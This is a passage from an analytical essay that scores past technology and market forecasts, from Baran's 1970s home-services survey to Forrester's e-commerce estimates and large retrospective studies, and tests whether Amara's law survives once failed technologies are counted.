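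The dates were also wrong, though how wrong depends on the threshold. In *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (1975), Baran expected the market to start in about 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year. He published a second article in 1975 on why nothing had happened since the survey. Hough and Associates found much the same in 1979, when they revisited another list of about 400 services, which one of them had helped compile in 1970. Companies had adopted many of the business services, but almost no home services had appeared except alarms and some telephone banking.

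The first text services for home computers opened in 1979, and a generous judge could count that as the market starting on time. But they had few customers and ran over ordinary telephone lines, whereas Baran's survey was about broadband. If the market began with the commercial internet, around 1995, the signed timing error is +15 years and the pace ratio is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4. *Forecasting the Internet*, the Institute's own tribute to Baran, praises his foresight but says that many of the services were realized only in the decade before his death in 2011.

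Baran's $20 billion forecast might be an example of the long-run underestimate, but the comparison with actual spending is weak. The forecast equals about $116 billion in 2011 prices, and Americans spent about $200 billion on online shopping alone that year. The $200 billion is the price of the goods, whereas Baran was probably counting what households would pay for the service.

Other forecasters of the time were less definite. *Talk-Back TV* (Veith, 1976) reports that the journalist Ben Bagdikian gave two-way television services a 30% chance of being widespread by 1980 and a 51% chance by 1990. This is a small date distribution, with the remaining 49% for later or never. Veith himself was sure the services would come, and wrote that "our only mistake may be in expecting advances to come a lot faster" than was warranted. He was making the off-on-timing defence (it hasn't happened yet, but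 it will) before most of the forecasts had come due.

### The right number for the wrong technology

In 1982 the Institute published *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*, a study by John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and colleagues for the National Science Foundation. Teletext sent pages of text one way, over a television signal. Videotex was two-way and let people at a television or special terminal call up pages from a distant computer and send back orders or messages. Tydeman and colleagues estimated that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century, according to a news story reproduced in Pleasant's *HUMAN-NETS Digest V5 #73* (1982), a mailing list on computers and society.

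Videotex did well in France, where the state telephone company gave the terminals away, but it never caught on in the United States. Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* (2014) attributes this mainly to slow speeds and a lack of common standards. In August 2000, however, the Census Bureau found that 41.5% of American homes had internet access. If internet access counts as videotex, Tydeman and colleagues' forecast was within two percentage points at a horizon of 18 years, with a timing error of zero and a pace ratio of 1.

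There is a good argument for counting the internet as videotex. Besides its narrow definition, the study used the word as a general name for systems that "provide electronic information to the home", according to a notice reproduced by Library Technology Guides, and the internet is one of those. Tydeman and colleagues were also right about the uses, since they expected people to send messages, look things up, shop and bank. They warned that the same systems would carry information about a household's preferences and behaviour out of the home.

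The argument against these forecasters is that their number was right but was not reached in the way they expected. They expected the number of homes with two-way cable television to rise from 60,000 in 1981 to 10 million by 1990, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982), which required growth of 77% a year. Hough and Associates had collected early growth rates of older technologies to check forecasts like this one. Over their first ten years in the United States, telephones and cars each grew by 50% a year and television by 190%, so 77% was fast but possible. About 300,000 homes had two-way cable by 1983, according to *Information Technologies in the Home*, which was ahead of schedule, but growth then stalled. In *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, Elton (1991) reviewed a quarter of a century of attempts to launch such services and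 judged most of them unsuccessful.

Ten million homes would have been about a tenth of the country's households in 1990, when hardly any were online by any means. Anyone scoring the study that year would have called it a failure, but ten years later it looked almost perfect. The forecast matched the S-shaped curve only around the year they crossed, so a match to the last percentage point is weak evidence of skill.

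Two days after the news story, Lauren Weinstein, who had three teletext services at home as part of a trial, replied on the mailing list that if 40% of homes had two-way data services, almost two-thirds would not. This restated the forecast and was equally accurate. Weinstein's objections were more useful. Most trials gave people the service free, so they showed little about demand. Advertisers, on whom Tydeman and colleagues were relying to keep prices down, wanted better displays than a screen of text could offer. Weinstein also doubted that people would tie up their only telephone line for long data calls, but was wrong about this, because most American homes online in 2000 did so.

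Amara's law is about the effects of technology, and Tydeman and colleagues expected those effects much too early. They pictured an American family of 1998 working and studying at home in an "electronic cottage", and suggested that networks of voters might end the two-party system. Walton (1982) reported to American teachers that family life and public education might change dramatically within 20 years. Only 3.3% of workers usually worked at home in the 2000 census, compared with 17.9% in 2021, after a pandemic had forced many to do so. Home access arrived on the forecast date, but working at home, one of its most important predicted effects, took another two decades.

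### Online shopping in the boom

By the late 1990s forecasters no longer had to guess which technology people would use to shop online. The research firm Forrester predicted in *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* (1999) that American online sales would grow about 56% a year, from $20.2 billion in 1999 to more than $184 billion in 2004.

The Census Bureau put online retail sales at only about $70 billion in 2004. They passed $184 billion in 2011, which gives an error of +7 years and a pace ratio of 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42. But the Census Bureau leaves out travel bookings, which Forrester included, as InternetNews' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003* (1998) shows for an earlier forecast. Forrester counted $145 billion in sales in 2004, according to RetailWire's *Online Retailing*, and put 2005 sales at $172 billion. Sales then needed to grow by only 7% to pass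 $184 billion in 2006, and Forrester expected 14%. On that count, the error is about +2 years and the pace ratio is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71.

Forrester's count is the fairer test because it measures what the firm was forecasting, although it means Forrester is judging its own forecast. The 1999 starting point was also uncertain. ClickZ's *Maybe the End Can Wait* gives another estimate of that year's sales, $33.1 billion, from the trade group Shop.org and the Boston Consulting Group.

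Forrester's forecast was too high almost entirely because it overestimated the number of shoppers. The firm expected 49 million households to spend an average of $3,738 each online in 2004. About 37 million households shopped online that year and spent $145 billion, or about $3,900 each. Forrester's estimate of spending per household was close, though slightly low, but it was too optimistic about how quickly the remaining households would start shopping online.

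Forrester's forecasts from three successive years can be checked against its later counts:

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Forrester's later count | Signed timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $108 billion in 2003 | Already $145 billion in 2004 | +1 year at most |
| 1999 | $184 billion in 2004 | $145 billion in 2004 | About +2 years |
| 2000 | $269 billion in 2005 | $172 billion in 2005 | About +4 years, at 14% growth a year |

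The forecasts got worse as the boom went on. The last, in *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* (2000), came out when online retailers were already "dropping like flies", in the words of a Forrester analyst. Forrester had just raised its estimate for 2000 by 16%. Sales were still growing, but Forrester wrongly assumed they would keep growing as fast as they had in the best years.

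Forrester's own later figures are less useful for scoring forecasts for 2010 and beyond, because the firm had probably stopped counting travel by 2015. In 2005 it forecast $329 billion for 2010, and APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester* gives $334 billion for what is evidently 2015. That suggests an error of +5 years, but the 2015 figure is close to the Census Bureau's, so it probably isn't comparable with the forecast.

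### Webvan

Forrester also expected shoppers to move on from easy purchases to routine ones such as groceries by 2004. Baran's panel had considered grocery ordering in 1970, and Tydeman and colleagues had imagined a home computer that reordered paper towels by itself. Webvan, an American company, started delivering groceries around San Francisco in 1999 and signed a contract worth about $1 billion for a chain of automated warehouses. It went bankrupt in July 2001, after losing more than $800 million.

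Amazon started grocery deliveries in Seattle in 2007 and hired several former Webvan managers to run them. Mick Mountz, another Webvan veteran, founded the warehouse robot company Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012. Instacart started in 2012 without any warehouses, and paid people to collect orders from existing supermarkets using smartphones that they and the customers already owned. Grocery delivery, like video calling, became much cheaper to offer once other people had paid for the equipment.

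Ten years before Webvan failed, Elton pointed out that one company's service is more likely to fail than the whole class of such services, because the class fails only if every member does. He thought that many new services would "take much longer than expected to succeed in some modified form", which fairly describes grocery delivery. That eventual success did not help Webvan's shareholders, who had invested in only one member of the class. Elton also insisted that some classes do fail, so forecasters must estimate the chance that nobody will want the service within a reasonable time. The usual methods omitted this step and assumed success.

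### Krugman and the fax machine

In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman made the opposite mistake. He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". Ridley quotes the remark as an example of the scepticism that follows a disappointment, but Krugman was writing during the boom. Share prices of internet companies kept rising until March 2000.

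Krugman's reason was that most people have little to say to each other, so a network gains less from each new member than enthusiasts supposed. There was already evidence against this by 1991, when Elton noted that the designers of videotex had meant it to deliver published information but that communication between users had turned out to be very important. The internet's growth also didn't slow as Krugman expected. The share of American homes with access rose from 26% at the end of 1998 to half in September 2001, according to the Census Bureau.

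The fax comparison is hard to score because nobody has a good figure for the economic effect of the fax machine, but very few economists would defend it today. It has some support in the Census Bureau's count, which put online sales at only about 2% of American retail sales in 2005, but shopping was a small part of what people did online. We can check Krugman's prediction that the number of jobs for IT specialists would grow more slowly and then fall. The government's count of computer and mathematical jobs fell from about 2.9 million in 2000 to under 2.8 million in 2002, then climbed to 3.3 million by 2008. Krugman was right for about two years, but because of a stock market crash and not, as he had expected, because computing was improving more slowly.

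"It was all hype" is also a forecast, of a small effect at every later date. It can do as much harm as the hype did, for example if a retailer decides in 2001 that it doesn't need a website. Sceptics usually escape scoring because they don't give a date. Krugman did, so people can still hold his remark against him. His forecast was wrong about the outcome, and it has no signed timing error because he expected no large effect to arrive.

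Predicting that companies will fail is different from predicting that their technology will fail. ClickZ reported that Forrester and another research firm, GartnerGroup, had predicted the end of many of the world's online retailers. They were right, and Forrester was also right that total online sales would keep growing. Anyone who concluded from Webvan's collapse that people would never buy groceries online confused the two predictions.

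### Service, technology and date

| Forecast | Service | Technology | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baran, from the 1970 survey | Mostly right | Mostly wrong | About 15 years early |
| Tydeman and colleagues, 1982 | Mostly right | Wrong, unless "videotex" includes the internet | Right for access, early for effects |
| Forrester, 1999 | Right | Right | 2 to 7 years early |
| Krugman, 1998 | Expected little use for it | Right | Expected no large effect by 2005 |

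Forrester and Krugman named the right technology because it already existed. Baran could only describe what people would want to do, and his list has held up better than the Institute's later videotex forecast, probably because wants change more slowly than machines. Households already shopped, banked and followed the news. He said much less about what people would do for each other online, and nearly every service on his list is provided by a business or a library. Greenstein argues in his Digitopoly column that nobody in 1995 could have designed the commercial internet of 2025, because the knowledge did not exist in any one place. This is compatible with Baran's success, since listing services is very different from designing a working industry.

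These four forecasts fit only half of Amara's law. Baran and Forrester were too early, as the law predicts for the short run, although Baran was looking ten years ahead. The law also predicts that distant forecasts will be too low, but the most distant date, in the 1982 study, was right for access and too early for effects. Only Krugman's forecast, which looked seven years ahead, was clearly too low. But people remember these forecasts for being strikingly right or embarrassingly wrong, which makes them a poor sample of forecasters' usual errors.

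## Timing errors in hundreds of old forecasts

A fairer sample would include every checkable forecast from a set of documents chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) came close to this. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, did the analysis for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how far it could trust long-range forecasts when making grants.

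### Sixteen documents, 423 forecasts

The foundation chose 17 documents whose writers had made a serious effort to predict what was likely at least ten years ahead. They included *The Limits to Growth* (1972), United Nations population projections and two NASA studies of space technology. Mullins dropped one because it only quoted other people's forecasts. The other 16 date from 1964 to 2000, and the team extracted 769 forecasts from them. Eight were too vague to check. The team determined the outcomes of 435 of the rest but lacked the time or evidence to check the others. It then removed 12 forecasts with errors of more than 23 years, which left 423 for the statistics.

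Mullins reports both the signed timing error and the absolute error, which is the same number without its sign. If two forecasts miss by +10 and −10 years, their average signed error is zero, which looks perfect, but their average absolute error is ten years.

A forecast succeeds if the event happens within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, which is 7 to 13 years after the forecast. This gives a pace ratio between 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77, and 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43. Romnes's videophone forecast fails all three thresholds discussed earlier, while the 1982 videotex forecast passes if internet access counts.

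Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded. The rate was 41% for population, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, 31% for energy, 29% for the environment and 19% for the economy. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, and concluded that every forecasting method beat guessing. But Mullins tested only whether any method was significantly worse than guessing, and finding none is not evidence that all of them were better. Surveys of experts succeeded only 17% of the time.

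Mullins gives average errors by forecasting method, but not by subject. The table leaves out two small groups with 15 forecasts between them.

| Method | Forecasts | Event happened | Within the window | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 78 | 52 | 38 | +0.6 years | 5.4 years |
| Computer models | 107 | 63 | 41 | −1.4 years | 5.0 years |
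| Judging trends without figures | 36 | 25 | 15 | −0.4 years | 7.3 years |
| Scenarios | 128 | 64 | 40 | −0.8 years | 6.7 years |
| Surveys of experts | 58 | 19 | 10 | −6.3 years | 10.1 years |

Across all the methods, the events that happened were on average about one year earlier than forecast, and the typical miss in either direction was about six years. Mullins concluded that long-range forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late. The expert forecasts differ from this pattern, with events happening six years sooner than predicted, but nearly all of them come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report. All the forecasts in the third row come from one NASA study. The table therefore compares a handful of documents at least as much as it does methods.

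### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Mullins found that forecasts were no more accurate at one horizon than at another. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. This is less surprising given that the window for counting a forecast as correct grows with the horizon, from three years on either side for a ten-year forecast to nine for a 30-year one. A forecaster could exploit this by naming a distant date.

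Mullins's own model of guesswork shows how much this matters. It assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, so the chance of a lucky hit is the width of the window divided by 59:

10 years ahead: (1 + 2 × 3) ÷ 59 = 7 ÷ 59 = 12%

30 years ahead: (1 + 2 × 9) ÷ 59 = 19 ÷ 59 = 32%

The ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses would have. The forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did only a little better than guesses at 30 years. The forecasts with the shortest horizons also missed by about 3.3 fewer years than those with the longest, though the difference was not statistically significant. So the equal success rates mean that forecasters judged the speed of events, as measured by the pace ratio, about equally well at every distance, but not that a date 30 years away is as reliable as one ten years away.

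An earlier paper from the same group, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Mullins and colleagues, 2013), applied the same 30% window to forecasts about technology alone. About 38% succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% beyond that. As in the later study, early and late misses were equally common.

The choice of documents probably explains much of the gap between the two success rates for long-range technology forecasts, 14% and 37%. NASA's two studies supplied 65 of the forecasts that Mullins checked, and 34 of those succeeded. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, the other technology forecasts succeeded 13 times in 63, or 21%. That is much closer to 14%, and no better than the estimated rate for random guessing.

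Accuracy also depends on the subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) checked experts' judgments about world politics over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over longer periods on subjects where expertise had not helped with short-range forecasts.

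### Forecasts that were never about timing

Luke Muehlhauser chose the documents for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, but he was disappointed with what he could learn from the results. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and many worded their forecasts too vaguely to judge. In 1964, for example, RAND's experts expected a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet fulfilled this forecast in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

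Muehlhauser's more serious complaint was about the timing errors. Mullins read every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, but many forecasters had only described what a certain year would be like. Open Philanthropy cites a 1975 forecast of the antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so Mullins counted the forecast as a failure, 13 years too late. Another forecaster said in 1978 that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The real figure was close, at 58.5%, but the share had reached 55% in 1985, so Mullins counted this forecast as a failure too, five years too late.

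Forecasts of no change caused a different problem because they have no arrival year. One said that the world would have fewer than seven billion people in 2000. Many forecasts like this received a timing error of zero.

Both practices affect the balance between early and late misses. Counting an existing state of affairs as an early arrival adds negative errors, and giving undated forecasts an error of zero pulls the average towards zero. The first effect is most extreme in the 12 forecasts that Mullins removed. Nine of them had negative errors, and in five cases the event had happened before the forecast. For instance, RAND's experts expected soldiers to have a light rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. The finding that forecasts are as likely to be early as late is therefore weaker than it looks, even for events that did happen. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major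 conclusions from the study, though he thought the collection of forecasts could be useful to someone who judged them differently.

### Studies with higher scores

Other researchers have reported much higher accuracy at long range, mostly by asking an easier question.

In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Parente and Anderson-Parente checked in 2011 and found that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Coin flips would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so this is decent but not overwhelming evidence of skill. The score measures only whether developments happened within the 30 years, so one that came in 1983 would count the same as one that came in 2010.

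Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, repeated the exercise with the 1987 forecasts of a panel of 50 professionals and scored "if" and "when" separately. The panel was right about 80% of the time on whether each of 31 developments would happen, and most of its mistakes were predictions of things that never happened. Its predicted dates were accurate to within one to five years. But the researchers established the actual dates by asking 12 other professionals, most of whom had worked in the field throughout, so those dates depend partly on memory.

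Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, assembled 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior army scientists gave each forecast a mark between 0 and 1, and the average was 0.76. That average is far above the 14% that Fye and colleagues found, but the rules were far more generous. A technology counted if it existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype or in experimental use, and a partly correct forecast earned part of a mark. A forecast lost no marks if the technology arrived long before 2020.

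Some of the 81 forecasts also contradict each other. One source predicted that a laser on a combat aircraft would be able to destroy another aircraft, while another predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have laser weapons. These predictions can't both come true, so the collection could never score 100%, however good any one forecaster was.

Kott and Perconti's most generous measure requires only that a forecast pointed to a field where research had made significant progress and was still going on. By that measure, 72 of the 81 forecasts (89%) were correct. This is the off-on-timing defence used as a scoring method. AT&T's Picturephone forecasts would probably have passed in 1980, when the service had failed but engineers were still working on video calls. The measure may be reasonable for a laboratory deciding what to research, but it is of very little use for judging when anyone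 will have a working product.

In their results, forecasts about sensors, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had found the same pattern in 100 forecasts for the year 2000 that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright attributes this to the cost of computing, which was already falling steadily in 1967 and so gave forecasters a trend to extend.

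Eight judges graded Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for Albright, and one of the grades was "Not Yet", for things that might still happen. They judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, and a "Not Yet" did not count as accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. On the most natural reading, they were hugely overconfident. We can judge this only because they gave some idea of their confidence, which few forecasters of the time did.

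### Japan's national surveys

Roughly every five years since 1970, the Japanese government has asked experts to forecast the next 30 years of science and technology, and it has checked earlier forecasts. The surveys use the Delphi method, as Baran did. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the status of the topics in each of the first five surveys about 20 years later.

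| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The success rate depends heavily on whether partly true forecasts count. After 20 years, 64% to 84% of the topics in each survey had come at least partly true, but only 10% to 28% had come fully true. The share that came fully true fell from survey to survey, which doesn't necessarily mean that experts got worse. According to NISTEP, the government's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, the later surveys had more topics, and more of them concerned basic science rather than applications.

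The 64% for the first survey is probably also too high. NISTEP checked 530 of the survey's 644 topics, those with forecast dates before 1991 and, apparently, those with later dates that had already come true. Counting these early successes while leaving out the other topics with later dates would raise the rate.

The judges recorded each topic's status when they checked it, not the year it arrived, so the shares don't show how late the topics were. A check at 20 years is also rather early for a survey that covers the next 30 years. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a later check of the fifth to seventh surveys, from the 1990s. Researchers looked for public evidence that a topic had come true and asked experts when the evidence was inconclusive. They also wanted to know why the other topics had not.

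### Why the success rates differ so much

These studies put long-range accuracy anywhere from 14% to 89%. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as success.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | Six subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
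| Albright | Technology, 33 years ahead | Judges' average grade | About 45% |
| Japan's first survey | Science and technology, checked after about 20 years | At least partly realised | 64% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Mental health care, 30 years ahead | Right about whether it would happen | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | Military technology, 20 to 30 years ahead | Exists by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

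The same forecasts can have very different success rates under different scoring rules. In Mullins's data, 248 of the 435 events (57%) had happened by the time of the study, including the 12 that the team later removed, but only 35% had happened within the window. Ignoring timing therefore raises the success rate by 22 percentage points. The success rate for Japan's first survey rises from 28% to 64% when partly realised topics count.

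The studies also start from different documents. Open Philanthropy chose careful ones, and Kott and Perconti excluded forecasts that were too vague to assess. No study compared the forecasts with what ordinary well-informed people would have said at the time, so a high success rate may only mean that the forecasts were easy. One of NASA's successes was a 1975 forecast that the space programme would collect more data in space between then and 2000 than it had in 1974.

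Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi survey and found that their forecasts had been too optimistic rather than balanced between early and late misses. Many of the contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

### Events that have not happened

Forecasts of events that have not happened have no timing error, so every study that averages these errors has to leave them out, even though they are often the worst forecasts.

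One of NASA's 1975 forecasts was that the largest spacecraft antennas working at a certain high frequency would be 180 metres across in 2000. They were about nine metres across that year, and nothing close to 180 metres existed in 2018, so no timing error can be calculated for that forecast. The forecast about collecting more data than in 1974 was off by half a year. Its date was the middle of the range, 1987.5, and Mullins's team dated the event to 1988 based on a source from about that time. If these were the only two forecasts, the average error would be half a year, and NASA's timing would look very accurate because the average leaves out the antenna forecast.

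Mullins counts events that never happened as failures in the success rate but excludes them from the average errors. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts have a timing error, so the finding that early and late misses are equally likely leaves out 187 forecasts, or 44%. Fye and colleagues defined success in the same way, so their comparison of early and late misses can cover only events that happened. All the predictions by Finley and Parente's panel were scored on whether the development occurred, but the timing accuracy of one to five years applies only to those that did.

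Studies that ignore dates can score forecasts that have not come true, but they have no timing errors to average. Kott and Perconti gave a missing technology a mark of zero, and the Japanese judges had a category for topics that had not come true. Half of the predictions from Parente and Anderson-Parente's panel were that something would not happen, so a prediction could be right when the event never happened.

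The date of the check also limits how early a forecast can appear to be. Many of Mullins's forecasts named the year 2000, and the team checked them by 2018. Such a forecast could be at most 18 years too early and still get a timing error, because events that took longer had not happened yet. It could be 30 years too late and stay in the data, at least until the team removed the 12 largest errors.

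A few late arrivals could change the result. The signed errors of the 236 events that happened add up to about −231 years. If 13 of the 187 missing events eventually happen, each 18 years after its forecast date, they will cancel this out, and any further late arrivals will make the average forecast too early. Some of the 187 events will never happen, and some of the forecasts were not about timing, so nobody can calculate the true average. But if the short-run half of Amara's law is true, the evidence for it would be in these missing forecasts.

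## Does the law hold once failed technologies are counted?

Averages of timing errors leave out events that never happened, which hides evidence for the short-run half of Amara's law. But leaving out failed technologies makes the long-run half look better supported than it is, because a technology that failed can't have changed the world more than people expected.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would begin with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed. It would need forecasts, made at the same time, of each technology's effect at a short and a long horizon, because the law makes a claim about each. Researchers would then measure the actual effect at both dates and enter a figure close to zero for any technology that had died.

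Few datasets meet both conditions. Mullins found early and late misses about equally common, but that average mixes different events at different horizons. The usual examples of the law fail the first condition. Ridley illustrates it with steam locomotives, electricity and the internet, all of which had succeeded long before he picked them. Richard Trevithick developed the first steam locomotive in 1802, and by 1814 most people thought it a neat idea with little practical use, until George Stephenson's engines proved them wrong. Plenty of other inventions must have seemed just as impractical after twelve years and then failed, but nobody quotes them as examples of Amara's law.

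Ridley also uses the human genome project as an example. When it released a first draft sequence in 2000, President Bill Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Ten years later critics were calling the project hype. Ridley thought that gene therapy and gene editing were starting to deliver on its promise. He may be right, but he was counting a recovery that had barely begun, and Clinton's remark can't be judged for decades.

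### Ten technologies, three successes

Suppose newspapers heavily cover ten new household technologies. The public expects each to be in 20% of homes after five years and 50% after 25 years. All ten reach only 5% by year 5. Three then reach 90% by year 25, while the other seven stay at 5%. The errors in the table are the expected share minus the actual share, in percentage points, so a positive error is an overestimate.

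| Year | Expected | Actual, each success | Actual, each failure | Average error, three successes | Average error, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 5% | +15 | +15 |
| 25 | 50% | 90% | 5% | −40 | +19.5 |

The last figure is (3 × −40 + 7 × 45) ÷ 10. Both halves of Amara's law hold if we count only the successes, but across all ten technologies the public expected too much, on average, in both the short run and the long run. With these numbers, at least six of the ten would have to succeed for the average long-run error to be negative.

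Even an unbiased forecaster would seem to underestimate the successes. Suppose somebody knows that three of the ten technologies will succeed but can't tell which. The best estimate for each one in year 25 is then 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5, or 30.5%. This forecaster's average error is zero over all ten technologies, but 30.5 − 90, or −59.5 points, over the three successes. So we would expect long-run underestimates in the famous cases even if nobody were biased.

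The short-run half of the law holds up better, because its error is +15 whichever technologies we count. But newspapers chose this list, and they probably cover technologies that people already expect a lot from. The list therefore favours the short-run claim, just as a list of successes favours the long-run claim. A fair list would include technologies that hardly anyone was talking about.

The long-run claim can also be true of the total but false of most technologies. Suppose we measure the effect in annual sales, and the public expects $50 billion from each of ten technologies in year 25, or $500 billion in all. Seven failures bring in $5 billion each, two successes bring in $90 billion each, and the third brings in $500 billion. Total sales are $715 billion, so the public underestimated the ten together although it overestimated seven of them. An investor with shares in all ten would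 see total sales beat expectations, but one who had picked a single technology at random would have a 70% chance of picking one that fell short. This result is harder to get if we measure the effect by the share of homes that have each technology, because that share can't exceed 100%.

### If it succeeds

Defenders of the law can reply that it applies only to technologies that succeed, and that the early effects of these disappoint people while the later ones surprise them. This is a reasonable reading of Amara's sentence, which mentions "the effect of a technology" and seems to assume there is one. Even on this reading, the law isn't always true. Video calling succeeded, but Molnar's 1969 forecast, which looked 31 years ahead, expected too much of it.

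The conditional version is also much less useful, because nobody knows in advance whether the condition holds. In year 5 of the example, all ten technologies are in 5% of homes. A forecaster who says that all ten will stay there is wrong by 85 points about three of them, and one who says that all ten are about to take off is wrong by 85 points about the other seven. The best forecast for each is still 30.5%, as it was at the start.

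A poor start doesn't prove that a technology will fail when successes start just as poorly. Early disappointment is a good sign only if successes disappoint people more often than failures do, though people often treat it as a stage that comes before recovery. If, among ten technologies, all seven failures but only two of the three successes disappoint early, then two of the nine disappointing technologies will succeed. That is a 22% chance of success, compared with 30% for all ten.

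The law can still help people plan for a technology's success, though it gives them no reason to expect that success. A city deciding how wide to dig a cable trench might reasonably ask how much capacity it would need if the technology worked, and then allow for more than the current forecast. This makes sense when spare capacity is cheap to add now and expensive to add later.

### Cost records for 66 technologies

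One test comes closer to these conditions, although it measures cost instead of effect. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For every past year the data allowed, they used only the data available by then to extend the recent trend up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts.

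Each forecast extended the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years. If a product's price fell from $100 to $59 in five years, about 10% a year, the forecast for ten years later is about $21. If the price is then $30, progress was slower than forecast.

Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although far fewer records were long enough to test. This slower decline runs against the second half of Amara's law.

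The result is limited as evidence about people, because these forecasts came from a formula that compounds growth automatically, which most people do badly. The public might therefore underestimate a technology in the long run even where the formula slightly overestimates it. But anyone who forecasts by extending a trend, as many professionals do, has no reason to raise their long-run forecasts.

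Individual forecasts missed by a lot. The average squared error grew roughly in proportion to

h + h² ÷ 5

where h is the horizon in years and 5 is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. This is 1.2 at one year and 30 at ten years, 25 times as much, so the typical error was five times as large. If large errors are about equally common in both directions, nearly half of all technologies will beat their long-range forecasts, some of them spectacularly. Those are the technologies people remember, and a collection of them would look like proof of Amara's law.

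Farmer and Lafond only partly avoided the selection problem. They wanted to study improving technologies, so they dropped the 13 of 66 whose data showed no significant improvement. Most of these were established products such as corn, sugar and crude oil, which were not expected to be transformative, but one was nuclear power. The rest of the sample depended on which cost records were available, and people rarely keep 20 years of prices for a product that vanished. These omissions probably make progress look faster than it was, so a complete sample might provide even stronger evidence against the long-run claim.

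The usual examples of Amara's law leave out technologies like nuclear power, from which forecasters kept expecting too much. Nuclear and solar power were equally new in 1958. The first commercial nuclear plant had opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. The price of solar modules fell from $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a factor of about 2,330. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose by a factor of two or three, and for several decades forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Anyone choosing examples of the law today would pick solar power.

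Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, forecast the costs of 51 products using the rule that costs fall by a fixed fraction each time total production doubles. They assumed that the forecaster already knew future production. This is reasonable for studying costs, but it rules out a test of Amara's law, which is mostly about how much of a technology people will make and use.

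### Gartner's hype cycle

The research firm Gartner has illustrated the same idea since the 1990s with its well-known "hype cycle," a curve on which expectations of a technology climb to a peak, fall into a trough of disillusionment, and then rise more gently to a plateau as people learn to use it productively. Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the curve each year.

Gartner's hype cycle curve has the selection problem built in, since it has no branch for a technology that falls into the trough and stays there. Gartner can mark a technology as likely to become obsolete before the plateau, but still plots it on the same curve. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies in the firm's reports.

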